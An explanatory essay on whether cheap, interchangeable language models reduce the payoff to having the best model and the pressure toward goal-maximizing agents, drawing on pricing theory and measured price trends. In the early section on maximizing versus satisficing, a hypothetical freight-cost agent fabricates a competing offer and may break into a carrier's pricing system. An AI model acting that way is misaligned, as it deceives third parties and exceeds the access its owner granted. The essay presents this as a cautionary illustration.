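# Does commoditization of language models weaken winner-take-all returns and the pressure toward maximizing AI agents?

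## What is the argument that cheap, interchangeable models could ease the pressure toward maximizing agents?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can write, answer questions and program computers. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell other businesses access to them. The price of a given level of performance has dropped steeply, and cheaper rivals follow the leaders closely. Economists call this process commoditization. Competing products become close substitutes, and buyers choose mainly on price, as they do with wheat or electricity.

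Commoditization helps determine who makes money from language models. It may also matter for AI safety, since firms increasingly run these models as agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe an AI agent as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments on somebody's behalf. It can use tools, communicate with other agents, and send and receive money. How hard its builders and users want it to push toward its goal depends partly on how much they gain from the last bit of performance, which depends on their market.

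If the best AI system earns far more than the second best, even a small edge is worth a lot. Firms will favour agents that pursue a goal without limit over agents that stop at "enough", because a firm that restrains its agents loses the edge to a rival that doesn't. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this pressure as a kind of selection, in which competition between laboratories and between countries produces more advanced systems and also favours more agentic and autonomous ones, which the paper considers more dangerous.

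An older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses high-frequency trading to make the economic case for AI that acts over AI that only advises. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading system spends on each decision, faster software can at most double the system's speed. A competitor that removes the overseer doesn't have this limit. But an AI that acts may still stop once it has done enough, so the worry about limitless pursuit also requires distinguishing agents that stop from agents that don't.

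### Maximizing and satisficing

A maximizing agent keeps seeking a higher score on its goal, with no level at which it stops. A satisficing agent stops once it reaches a set level of success. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea of satisficing to the American social scientist Herbert Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, which offered it as a correction to the view that administrators choose by maximizing. Simon's later paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the figure he was arguing against, the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options so well and calculates so skilfully that he can always find the highest attainable point on his scale of preferences.

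*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) distinguishes satisficing from maximizing with limited resources. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes, and what it does next depends on whether it has reached that range. In the paper's model, an agent whose threshold for acceptable outcomes is too high never settles and keeps exploring.

Suppose a furniture company spends $50,000 a month on freight and asks an agent to reduce the bill. A satisficing agent, told to get it below $40,000, collects quotes, finds a carrier that charges $38,500, reports the result and stops. A maximizing agent, told to make the bill as small as possible, finds the same carrier but keeps going. It reopens the contract, splits shipments to avoid a surcharge, invents a competing offer to pressure the carrier, and perhaps tries to get into the carrier's pricing system, because each of these might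 save a little more and nothing in its goal counts against them. Both agents may run on the same model with the same abilities, but only the satisficing agent has a point at which further savings stop counting.

One proposal for building such a limit into an AI system is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a set of actions, weighted for instance by how likely a human would be to take them, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top tenth or some other top fraction. Picking from the top tenth makes any single action at most ten times as likely as it was in the original set, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of picking from the whole set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from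 a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random apple is very probably fine, but searching for the "best" apple by a faulty standard may turn up only bad ones.

Strictly, a quantilizer has no threshold at which it stops. MIRI presents it as a way to make satisficing precise, and as preferable to a bare threshold because a satisficing agent might reach its threshold by building a maximizer.

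*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, discusses agents that optimize "less strongly" for their target. It predicts that restricting an agent's planning and execution across the board would significantly reduce performance and so would not be cost-effective. How much money a firm would lose as a result depends on how steeply its returns rise with performance.

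### How laboratories sell models, and what a lead can earn

Business customers commonly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The seller charges by the token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word, and usually quotes a price per million. According to the essay *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, the cost of a task is the cost per token times the number of tokens the task takes. A model with a higher price per token can therefore be cheaper for a given task: a model at $5 per million tokens that needs one million costs $5, while a model at $2 per million that needs three million costs $6.

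Sellers also differ in whether they release their models' weights, or parameters, the very large set of numbers set during training that determines how a model responds. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and any firm with suitable hardware can run the model, adapt it or sell access to it. Developers can switch between the two approaches or use both. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, since updated) notes that Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then introduced Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights, while OpenAI kept its flagship models closed and added open-weight ones.

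The remaining term, "convex payoff", means a reward that grows faster the further ahead one gets. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) give the example of a country whose AI is 5 percent better than its rival's, which might capture an extra 5 percent of world output. If its AI were 10 percent better, it might capture an extra 20 percent. The table compares their numbers with a reward that rises in proportion to quality.

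| Lead in quality over the nearest rival | Reward that keeps pace with the lead | Convex reward, after Goldstein and Salib |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |

In the right-hand column, where reward is convex, the first five points of lead bring a reward of 5 and the next five bring 15. If an owner uses a satisficing agent that stops at a five-point lead, the owner gives up the 15 that the next five points would have brought. That is three times the 5 the owner would give up if reward rose in proportion to quality.

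A winner-take-all market is harsher still, because a small lead in quality brings most of the sales or profit. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) capture part of this idea in a model of the AI race. Each developer's score is its own progress minus that of its best rival, so progress that the best rival matches adds nothing to its score.

### The five steps

The hopeful argument says that commoditization flattens this curve, and that a flatter curve leaves room for restraint.

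1. Rival models become close substitutes. For most work, a buyer gets nearly the same result from the best model and from the next few.
2. Buyers can switch. They can move to another supplier, or divide their work among several, without losing much money, time or quality.
3. A lead therefore earns little. A laboratory that charges far more than its rivals loses customers to them, so having the best model adds little profit over having the next best.
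4. Laboratories strain less to lead. With a smaller prize for being first, they have less reason to hurry or to take risks for the sake of a small advantage.
5. Limited agents can survive in the market. An agent that stops at "enough" still gives up some performance, but where extra performance earns little, the firms that build or use such an agent can stay in business.

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. Its parts come from people who were mostly addressing other questions, and the later parts have less support.

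Business commentators often claim that models are becoming substitutes for one another. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, told a London conference that models such as GPT and Gemini were becoming commodities. He saw no network or winner-takes-all effects among their makers, and said their only protection against competitors was access to enormous amounts of capital (Fortune, 2025).

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a July 2026 letter in which model developers, cloud firms and open-source organizations argued that open weights help customers avoid lock-in, where a buyer cannot practically leave a supplier. The letter is advocacy, since some signatories have a stake in open models, but it shows that people in the industry connect open weights with being able to switch suppliers.

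*Unit economics vs. the singularity* covers the steps from substitution to profit. It argues that ordinary business software earns high margins because customers find it impractical to change providers, and that AI laboratories have no such protection. Competitors can also train cheaper models on the outputs of better ones, a technique known as distillation. If the copies come close enough, competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. The essay also touches on step 4, suggesting that economics, not physics, may set the upper limit on how good models become. But it adds that a laboratory that cannot be the cheapest must remain the best to keep its customers, which counts against the argument.

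The most direct argument linking a smaller reward to a weaker race is a LessWrong post, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024). It considers a single company selling a closed model to customers who can also use a free open one. Customers will pay only for the difference in value between the two, so a better open model reduces the closed model's revenue. The post then considers whether the company should train a stronger model. If the open model stays as it is, it doesn't change how much revenue the upgrade would add. But if people expect the open model to overtake the company's current one, the upgrade becomes less attractive the better the coming open model is. The post concludes that better open models either reduce the incentive to race or leave it unchanged. It does not address what goals the resulting systems pursue.

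Two other works reach a conclusion similar to step 4 with different arguments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and put less of their computing power into research when arriving early does less to decide who wins. Gan mentions customers' ability to switch to a later model as one reason why arriving first might not decide the winner. But the model has no prices or demand, so the hopeful argument still needs a reason why cheap models would make arriving early less decisive. Goldstein and Salib point out that on a convex curve, nearly tied competitors are on the flattest part, where each investment in getting ahead gains them the least. They conclude that the United States and China should race less when they are close. The curve would have the same shape for laboratories.

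The last step of the argument has very little support. The closest is *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic model in which firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost when it behaves unsafely. These firms will therefore pay more for a safer AI model, so its provider gains by investing in safety. This gives a reason why buyers might accept, or even prefer, a more restrained product. But the paper covers safety investment in general and excludes catastrophic risks. It also doesn't address whether an agent that stops at "enough" could compete with one that never stops.

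### Three kinds of competitor

At least three parties compete, in different markets, and commoditization may affect each differently. The argument's phrase "the reward for being best" wrongly implies that only one party receives it.

For a laboratory that sells models, the reward for being best is the extra profit from having the most capable model. Steps 1 to 4 are only about this reward.

A firm that deploys an agent sells something other than the model, such as insurance or legal work, so the model is an expense. Suppose two firms rent the same model at the same low price. One uses it to answer routine customer letters, where a slightly better reply earns almost nothing extra. The other uses it to trade securities, where the firm that reaches an offer a moment sooner gets the whole trade. The lab that supplies the model earns the same thin margin from both, but a small improvement in performance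 is worth far more to the trading firm.

The agent may itself compete in an auction, a negotiation or a market where agents sell their services. Its "reward" is then whatever determines which agents their owners keep, copy or train further. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls such forces selection pressures and names training as the most salient one acting on today's systems. It adds that interacting with other adaptive agents can strengthen the pressure, especially where the agents need to cooperate or compete.

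In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small contest of this kind, in which twenty agents at a time earned money by answering arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose instructions were reworded from those of a profitable survivor. In one version, a wrong answer brought a heavy fine, and the share of correct answers rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In another, agents paid for every token they produced but nothing for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback, so they could not have deliberately exploited the rule. All of them ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two populations diverged because the payment rules differed, and changing the supplier or cutting the laboratory's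 profit would not have changed those rules.

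## How much is the best model worth when rivals compete on price?

The third step of the hopeful argument is that a lead in quality earns little. That depends on what a laboratory can charge when a rival sells nearly the same thing. Economists worked out most of the theory long before language models existed, and it supports only part of the claim.

### Two models and one buyer

Suppose two laboratories each spend $1 on computing when their model reviews a supply contract. A buyer would pay up to $10 for a review by the better model and up to $9 for one by the other. The follower, the laboratory with the weaker model, can cut its price to $1 without losing money, which would leave the buyer $8 ahead. The leader must leave the buyer at least as well off, so it can charge at most $2. Its margin is then $1, the difference in what the two reviews are worth to the buyer. The other $9 of value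 doesn't add to the leader's margin, because the buyer can get it from the follower for $1.

If the follower improves until its review is worth $9.90, buying it for $1 leaves the buyer $8.90 ahead, so the leader can charge no more than $1.10. The leader's margin falls from $1 to 10 cents, even though its review is as good as before. If the follower catches up completely, the laboratories undercut each other until the price reaches $1 and neither makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883.

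If quality means what the buyer would pay, and both models cost the same to run, then:

Profit per task = max(0, own quality − best rival's quality)

The "max" picks the larger of the two numbers, so a laboratory that is behind earns zero, however far behind it is. The formula leaves out the cost of training, which both laboratories have already paid by the time they set prices.

He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, derive nearly the same rule for AI that people use as an assistant. In their model, an AI system raises less skilled workers to its own level of capability and doesn't help workers who are already better. The follower sells at cost, while the leader charges cost plus slightly less than the gap in capability and takes every customer. But a leader that is far enough ahead charges a monopolist's price, because a higher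 one would drive away too many workers. Beyond that point, the rival's quality has no effect on the leader's price.

### A small lead still pays

The hopeful argument is right about profit per task. A leader that handles a million reviews a month earns $1 million from a $1 gap and $100,000 from a 10-cent gap. But total profit also depends on the number of tasks, and cheaper models attract more work. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* that firms respond to lower prices by building agents that reason for longer and use more tools, so total spending on models can rise while the price of a token falls. This is a theoretical result, and it holds only if a 1 percent price cut raises token use by more than 1 percent. If the leader ended up with ten million reviews a month, a 10-cent gap would earn the same $1 million that a $1 gap earned on one million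 reviews.

In this simple case, the slope (what a further improvement adds) doesn't fall as the lead shrinks. One more cent of lead adds one more cent of margin, whether the lead is already $1 or only 10 cents. The slope is zero for a laboratory that is behind, because moving from 50 cents behind to 40 cents behind still leaves it unable to sell at a profit. So the curve is flat until the two models tie, and then it turns upward. This kink makes the curve convex, and it stays at the tie however close the models are.

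A kink in profits gives a laboratory a reason to gamble. Suppose a laboratory is exactly tied with its rival and can train its next model in one of two ways. The cautious way will leave it tied, and the risky way has an even chance of putting it $1 ahead or $1 behind. Average quality is the same either way, but the cautious way earns nothing, while the risky way earns an average of 50 cents a task, because the laboratory collects $1 if it pulls ahead and loses nothing if it falls behind. If the steps are 10 cents instead of $1, the risky way earns an average of 5 cents a task, so the incentive to gamble is smaller but remains.

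Goldstein and Salib's convex curve was flattest where competitors are nearly tied, but under pure price competition the steep part begins right at the tie. He et al. prove a version of this. When two laboratories have equal models, neither earns back any of its training costs, and a tiny lead earns roughly its value to each customer times the number of customers. If 40 million workers use one of two equal models, a lead worth 10 cents a month to each of them is worth almost $4 million a month. So the tie is unstable whenever the extra capability costs less to train than the lead would earn.

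### Closer rivals and easier substitution

People use "commoditization" for two different changes, and the example so far covers only one of them. The quality gap between rival models may shrink, or buyers may find it easier to replace one model with another, for example because their software works with both or because they care less about one model's writing style. Both changes make the market look more like the market for wheat, but they have nearly opposite effects on the leader.

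The example assumed that every buyer moves for a penny. A common way to relax this is the logit formula, which economists use to predict how buyers divide among products. If two models sell at the same price, then:

Leader's share = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/m))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m, also in dollars, measures how much buyers' preferences between the two models vary for reasons unrelated to the quality gap. A large m means the models are poor substitutes. With a gap of $1 and m at $2, the leader gets 62 percent of buyers. If substitution becomes easier and m falls to 25 cents, the same $1 gap gives the leader 98 percent. If the gap then shrinks to 10 cents, its share drops to 60 percent. The leader's share depends only on the ratio of the gap to m, so it doesn't change if both shrink tenfold.

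Zhang and Zhang apply a formula of this kind to language models and find the same effect for models that trail the leader. A model loses value gradually as it falls behind if the models are weak substitutes, but if they are strong substitutes, a small gap wipes out most of its value, even though it works as well as ever.

Prices won't stay equal, because a follower about to lose 98 percent of the market will cut its price and a leader with loyal buyers will raise its own. In the logit model, each seller's most profitable margin is m divided by the fraction of the market it doesn't have, so a seller with half the market and m at $2 would add $4 to its costs. The table shows both sellers' prices, solved together, with running costs of $1 as before. Profit is averaged over all buyers, including those who chose the other seller.

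| Gap | m | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's share | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $2.00 | $5.36 | $4.69 | 54% | $2.36 | $1.69 |
| $1.00 | $0.25 | $2.04 | $1.33 | 76% | $0.79 | $0.08 |
| $0.10 | $2.00 | $5.03 | $4.97 | 50% | $2.03 | $1.97 |
| $0.10 | $0.25 | $1.54 | $1.47 | 53% | $0.29 | $0.22 |

From the first row to the second, easier substitution cuts the leader's profit by two thirds and wipes out nearly all of the follower's. Anyone watching the industry's earnings would call this commoditization. Yet the return to being best, which is the difference between the two profits, rises from 67 cents to 71 cents. A smaller gap between the models does shrink that return, to about 7 cents in the bottom two rows, whatever m is.

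The curve also bends more sharply when substitution is easy. With a $1 gap and m at $2, the leader and the follower gain about equally from improving: one more cent of quality adds about 0.4 cents to the leader's profit and 0.3 cents to the follower's. With m at 25 cents, the leader gains 0.7 cents and the follower less than 0.1. As m approaches zero, the curve turns into the kink of the simple example. This is awkward for the hopeful argument, because its second step, that buyers can switch, makes the payoff more convex. Any reduction in the prize therefore has to come from the first step, that models become close in quality.

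These figures assume two sellers with one model each, equal costs, and buyers who always buy from one or the other. In *On the Existence of Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Logit Demand*, Morrow and Skerlos (2010) prove that stable prices exist under much looser assumptions. They also conclude that such markets need a richer demand model than logit. One of their reasons is that, under common assumptions, logit requires a firm with several products to put a lower markup on the one buyers value more, which is hard to reconcile with how firms sell their flagship products.

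The size of m for language models is an empirical question. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, found that expensive closed models kept heavy usage despite far cheaper open ones. It concluded that the market "has not yet commoditized". OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, so difficulty switching is unlikely to explain why they kept using expensive ones. But the study compared usage with cost across models of very different quality. Buyers who stay with an expensive model because it is much better may readily switch to a cheaper one that is equally good.

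### Buyers who value quality differently

Real buyers also differ in how much they would pay for the same improvement. Shaked and Sutton (1982), in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, showed that this alone can let both sellers avoid a price war. In their model, two firms choose the quality of their products and then set prices. Buyers have the same tastes but different incomes, and richer buyers will pay more for a given gain in quality. If the products are equally good, revenue is zero, as Bertrand said. If they differ in quality, richer buyers pay a higher price for the better product, the rest buy the other, and both firms make money.

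By Shaked and Sutton's formulas, if the richest buyer has three times the income of the poorest and one product is 10 percent better than the other, the better product sells to five sixths of buyers and brings in about 23 times as much revenue. Both firms' revenue grows as the better product improves, because a wider gap makes them compete less on price. With only two firms, the follower has a reason to stay behind, because its revenue falls as its quality nears the leader's.

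The follower's willingness to stay behind would support the hopeful argument, but this result depends on there being only two firms. With three or more, Shaked and Sutton find that at least two choose the highest possible quality and every firm's revenue is zero. (Their proof assumes that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest; a wider spread could leave room for more firms.) The frontier already has at least three serious sellers in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

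He and colleagues think that language models don't fit this theory even with two sellers. Any worker less skilled than both models gains the same amount from moving to the better one, so the sellers can't divide the market into richer and poorer segments, and the leader takes every customer. This follows from their assumption that AI only makes up for missing skill. But *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which draws on usage records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure, found that no single model dominated across uses and that demand for intelligence varied widely.

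That variety helps the leader more than the average gap suggests. Suppose a hundred tasks consist of ninety routine customer letters and ten securities trades. An open-weight model does any of them for $1, and the leader's model also costs $1 per task to run. The leader's model is worth 5 cents more than the open one on a letter and $5 more on a trade. If the leader must set one price, it can charge $1.05 and earn $5 from all hundred tasks, or charge $6 and earn $50 from the trades alone, so it will give up the letters. Its lead is still worth $50 even though the models are practically interchangeable on nine tasks in ten, as the argument's first step requires.

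The leader can earn slightly more, $54.50, by adding a cheaper model that is as good as its best one at letters but no better than the open model at trades. It sells the cheaper model for $1.05 and keeps charging traders $6. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, work out the general version of this problem. A laboratory can't see how much each task is worth to a customer, so it offers a menu and lets customers choose. In their model, customers who differ across any number of tasks can be ranked by a single number that sums up their demand. The most profitable menu then consists of spending commitments, in which a customer pays for a budget and spends it on tokens priced at the cost of running the model. The laboratory makes its profit on what it charges for the budget, so its profit can't be inferred from token prices.

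*The Economics of Large Language Models*, a set of slides for a talk on this work, also considers a leading laboratory that faces an open model anybody can sell at cost. The slides divide customers into three groups, any of which may be empty. Customers with low demand use only the open model. Customers in the middle buy from the leader, which sells them just enough that they don't bother to top up with open-model tokens. Customers with the highest demand get the same amount of service from the leader as they would if the open model didn't exist. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview for the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin says the leader should lower its prices for mid-range users, while high-value users stay with premium models. Open competition therefore reduces the leader's profit from customers with lower demand first, and the customers for whom the best model matters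 most are the last to leave.

He et al. reach the opposite conclusion about menus. If all buyers gain equally from quality, each picks the model that offers the most quality for its price, so only one model on the menu sells and the effort spent on the others is wasted. Laboratories do sell several models at different prices, which suggests they believe their customers differ.

### Limited computing power

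Bertrand's result also assumes that a seller who cuts its price can serve every customer. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) dropped that assumption in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*. Their two firms sell identical products, but each must decide how much capacity to build before either sets a price. This leads to the outcome Antoine Augustin Cournot predicted in 1838 for firms that choose quantities, and the price stays above cost.

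In the paper's introductory example, the market price is $10 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs $1. Under Bertrand competition, the price falls to $1. If the two firms commit to capacity first, each builds enough for three units, the price is $4, and each firm earns $9. A firm that has sold all it can produce gains nothing by undercutting its rival, since it couldn't serve the extra customers. The paper doesn't present this as a description of any real industry, and calls it "witless" to argue in the abstract over whether Bertrand or Cournot was right. Still, the chips and data centers that laboratories must secure before they can serve customers are an obvious counterpart to capacity.

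In Zhang and Zhang's model, the price of a token is the sum of its basic running cost, a markup for market power, and a congestion charge that rises as the laboratory's computers fill up. The congestion charge is five times as high at 90 percent of capacity as at 50 percent, and it grows without limit as usage approaches full capacity. They chose the formula for this charge to represent a hard physical limit and did not estimate it from prices.

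The second-best laboratory also profits from this kind of scarcity. In the Kreps and Scheinkman example, two firms with identical products each earn $9, so the return to being best is zero. Margins can therefore be high across the industry when leading adds little profit. These margins may also disappear when new data centers open, even if the models' relative quality stays the same.

### Which prices would settle it

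We can learn little about the third step from falling token prices, the usual evidence for commoditization. In the contract review example, if better chips cut both laboratories' running costs from $1 to 10 cents, the follower's price drops to 10 cents and the leader's drops from $2 to $1.10. Every buyer gets a large price cut, but the leader still earns $1, which is now about nine tenths of its price instead of half.

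For commoditization to weaken winner-take-all returns, the leader's premium has to shrink in dollars, and by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows. The premium is the difference between the leader's price and its best rival's price for the same task, adjusted for any difference in running costs. In the logit table, where costs are equal, it matches the leader's extra profit per buyer in every row.

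Price ratios are a poor measure of how much the best model is worth. In June 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fable is presumably more expensive to run, which would explain some of the difference, and the two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. DeepSeek was also months behind, so the relevant comparison is with the models OpenAI and Google were selling that month, which limited what Anthropic could charge.

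Benchmark scores can't replace price data. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found that open models were 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. If benchmarks measured everything buyers pay for, closed models would have had to match the open price or lose their customers. Either the scores miss something that matters to buyers, such as reliability, or the models are weaker substitutes than the scores imply. In both cases, the gap in benchmark scores could shrink without reducing the premium for closed models.

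Even a small premium would be hard to interpret, because a laboratory that chooses not to charge more will look, for a while, just like one that can't. Smolin notes that laboratories charge software developers a flat price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount. In his theory, sellers price this way when they put growth ahead of profit. One way to tell whether a laboratory could charge more is to see what happens when it raises its prices and an equally good rival doesn't.

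## How far have language-model prices fallen, and what exactly fell?

When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it charged $60 per million input tokens. By February 2025, Google was charging 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far more capable model, which is a 600-fold drop. But throughout 2025, the average price developers paid per token hardly changed, and the cost of running the newest record-setting model on a test rose.

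These facts are compatible because they come from four different measures. The list price is what a seller publishes. The price at fixed performance is the lowest price of any model that reaches a given score, so the model that sets it can change over time. The average price paid is what customers spend divided by the tokens they use. The cost per finished task depends on the token price, how many tokens the task takes, and how often the model gets it right.

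### List prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 list prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorts the models into three tiers by price. Prices for economy models, which cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, halved every 1.10 years. Prices for mid-tier models, which cost 50 cents to $5, halved every 1.55 years. Prices for flagship models, which cost more than $5, showed no steady decline.

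The fits are weak. Time explains 19 percent of the variation among 23 economy prices, 31 percent among 25 mid-tier prices and 3 percent among 12 flagship prices. Because the tiers depend partly on price, a flagship that drops to $4 may no longer count as a flagship, which hides the decline. Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship but measures the mid-tier decline from GPT-4's $30 price. The data do show that prices fell for cheap models, but there are too few flagship prices to show much about that tier.

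The list price of a given closed model rarely changes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found that closed models changed price in 1.8 percent of weekly observations, compared with 5.5 percent for open ones. New versions often launched at the old version's price, as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did when it followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers then got a better model for the same money, an improvement that list prices don't reflect.

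### The price of a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured how the price of a given level of performance changes after a model first reaches it. It started with a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched or beat that score at a lower price than any earlier model that had done so. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices.

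GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, on a blend of three parts input to one part output. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 percent on the same questions as GPT-4 and cost 12 cents per million tokens. A line fitted to the prices of these two models and the ones between them falls 40-fold a year.

Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, across six benchmarks and a range of scores. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI is less sure that they will last. Some of the trends are based on as few as four models. Each trend also starts with a model that had just set a record, when its developer had the least competition, so the starting price tends to be the highest for that level of ability.

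Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying token counts by the lowest available prices. Its price data cover April 2024 to November 2025. The paper estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

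The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

These figures are much lower than Epoch AI's, partly because Gundlach and colleagues include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use many more tokens. Epoch AI left those models out because a price per token would make them look misleadingly cheap. But token counts can't explain the whole gap. When Epoch AI recalculated six of its trends using the cost of a full evaluation, the biggest change was from a 400-fold to a 200-fold fall per year.

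The measured rate of price decline depends heavily on the score chosen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost fell 31-fold a year within the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold within the lowest. Their analysis also starts a year later than Epoch AI's and includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Any single rate for "the price of AI" therefore depends on the choice of benchmark, score and starting date.

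### What buyers paid in 2025

Developers on OpenRouter paid about $1 per million input tokens throughout 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They paid $2 to $4 per million output tokens, with no lasting trend. The same study found that the lowest price of a model in GPT-4's class had fallen about a thousandfold in two years.

Developers content with GPT-4's abilities could have cut their price per token by 99.9 percent, but most used falling prices to get better models instead of smaller bills. On the study's intelligence index, where GPT-4 scores 0.24, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. Still, about 90 percent of tokens came from models scoring roughly 0.6 or less, when the best available scored over 0.7.

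The table puts the measures on a common scale.

| Measure | Source | Change | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token at a fixed score | Epoch AI | Down 50-fold a year (median) | 2 months |
| Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score, science and mathematics | Gundlach and colleagues | Down 5- to 12-fold a year | 3 to 5 months |
| List price, economy tier | Du | Down 1.9-fold a year | 13 months |
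| List price, mid tier | Du | Down 1.6-fold a year | 19 months |
| Average price paid in 2025 | *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* | Roughly flat | None |

The more closely a measure follows what customers chose to buy, the less the price fell.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the average price paid began to fall too. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), a letter from the corporate spending platform Ramp, reports that American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in early September, a drop of 41 percent. The daily token data in Ramp's earlier letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, came from customers of its tool for managing token spending, among whom technology firms are slightly overrepresented. The price index presumably draws on the same customers.

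In an interview for Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributed the decline to laboratories cutting their prices and customers moving to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September. But Ramp notes that this share was still higher than at the start of July, so the move to cheaper models explains only part of the decline.

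Roytburg also mentions the LLM Expenditure Index from the data company Silicon Data. In June, the trading firm Citadel Securities noted that the index had started to fall. The firm attributed this to a split between a few technology-heavy firms that can afford frontier models and the rest of the economy, which uses everyday ones. Such a split in who buys which model could lower the index even if no seller had cut a price.

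A third series, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index*, covers software developers whose applications send requests to models through Vercel, a web-hosting company. Its first data came from more than 200,000 teams. Vercel reported in August that the average price per token rose almost 20 percent in May, held steady in June and fell 13.6 percent in July. The price fell much more in the autumn, to 43.3 percent of its April level, according to Vercel's October figures, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf 2026).

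The May figure shows how an average can mislead. DeepSeek's very cheap models went from under 1 percent of Vercel's tokens to 17 percent that month, while their share of spending stayed near 1 percent. That alone should have lowered the average price per token. It rose by almost 20 percent instead, so customers must have paid around 40 percent more per token for all other models. In June, Vercel found, open-weight models handled 29 percent of tokens for less than 4 percent of spending, so the average closed-model token cost about ten times as much as the average open one. With a price gap this large, a modest shift in usage between the two groups can change the average more than a price cut does.

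None of these series directly continues the flat line from 2025, because they cover different customers. The OpenRouter figures also leave out sellers' discounts on repeated text, which can make up most of an agent's bill.

### The cost of a finished task

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, half the $30 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Input tokens cost $3 per million for Kimi K3 and $5 for Sol. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares the cost of running both models on the same large set of tests. The tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3 and $3,443 with Sol, a saving of only 29 percent. Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens during the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. It was also less than half as fast as Sol, which matters to customers waiting for an answer.

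For agents, even the input and output prices together can be a poor guide. At each step an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far, and sellers charge a much lower rate, the cache-read price, for text that their computers have already processed. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps, and at each one it rereads an average of 50,000 tokens and writes 500. Over the session it reads 5 million cached tokens and writes 50,000. Leaving aside a small charge for new input, the bill at two different cache-read prices is:

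| | Cache reads at $1 per million | Cache reads at $0.25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million cached tokens | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| 50,000 output tokens at $50 per million | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Session | $7.50 | $3.75 |

The prices are the ones Woolf lists for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Both models had the same input and output prices, so a customer who compared only those would have missed that the cost of this session fell by half.

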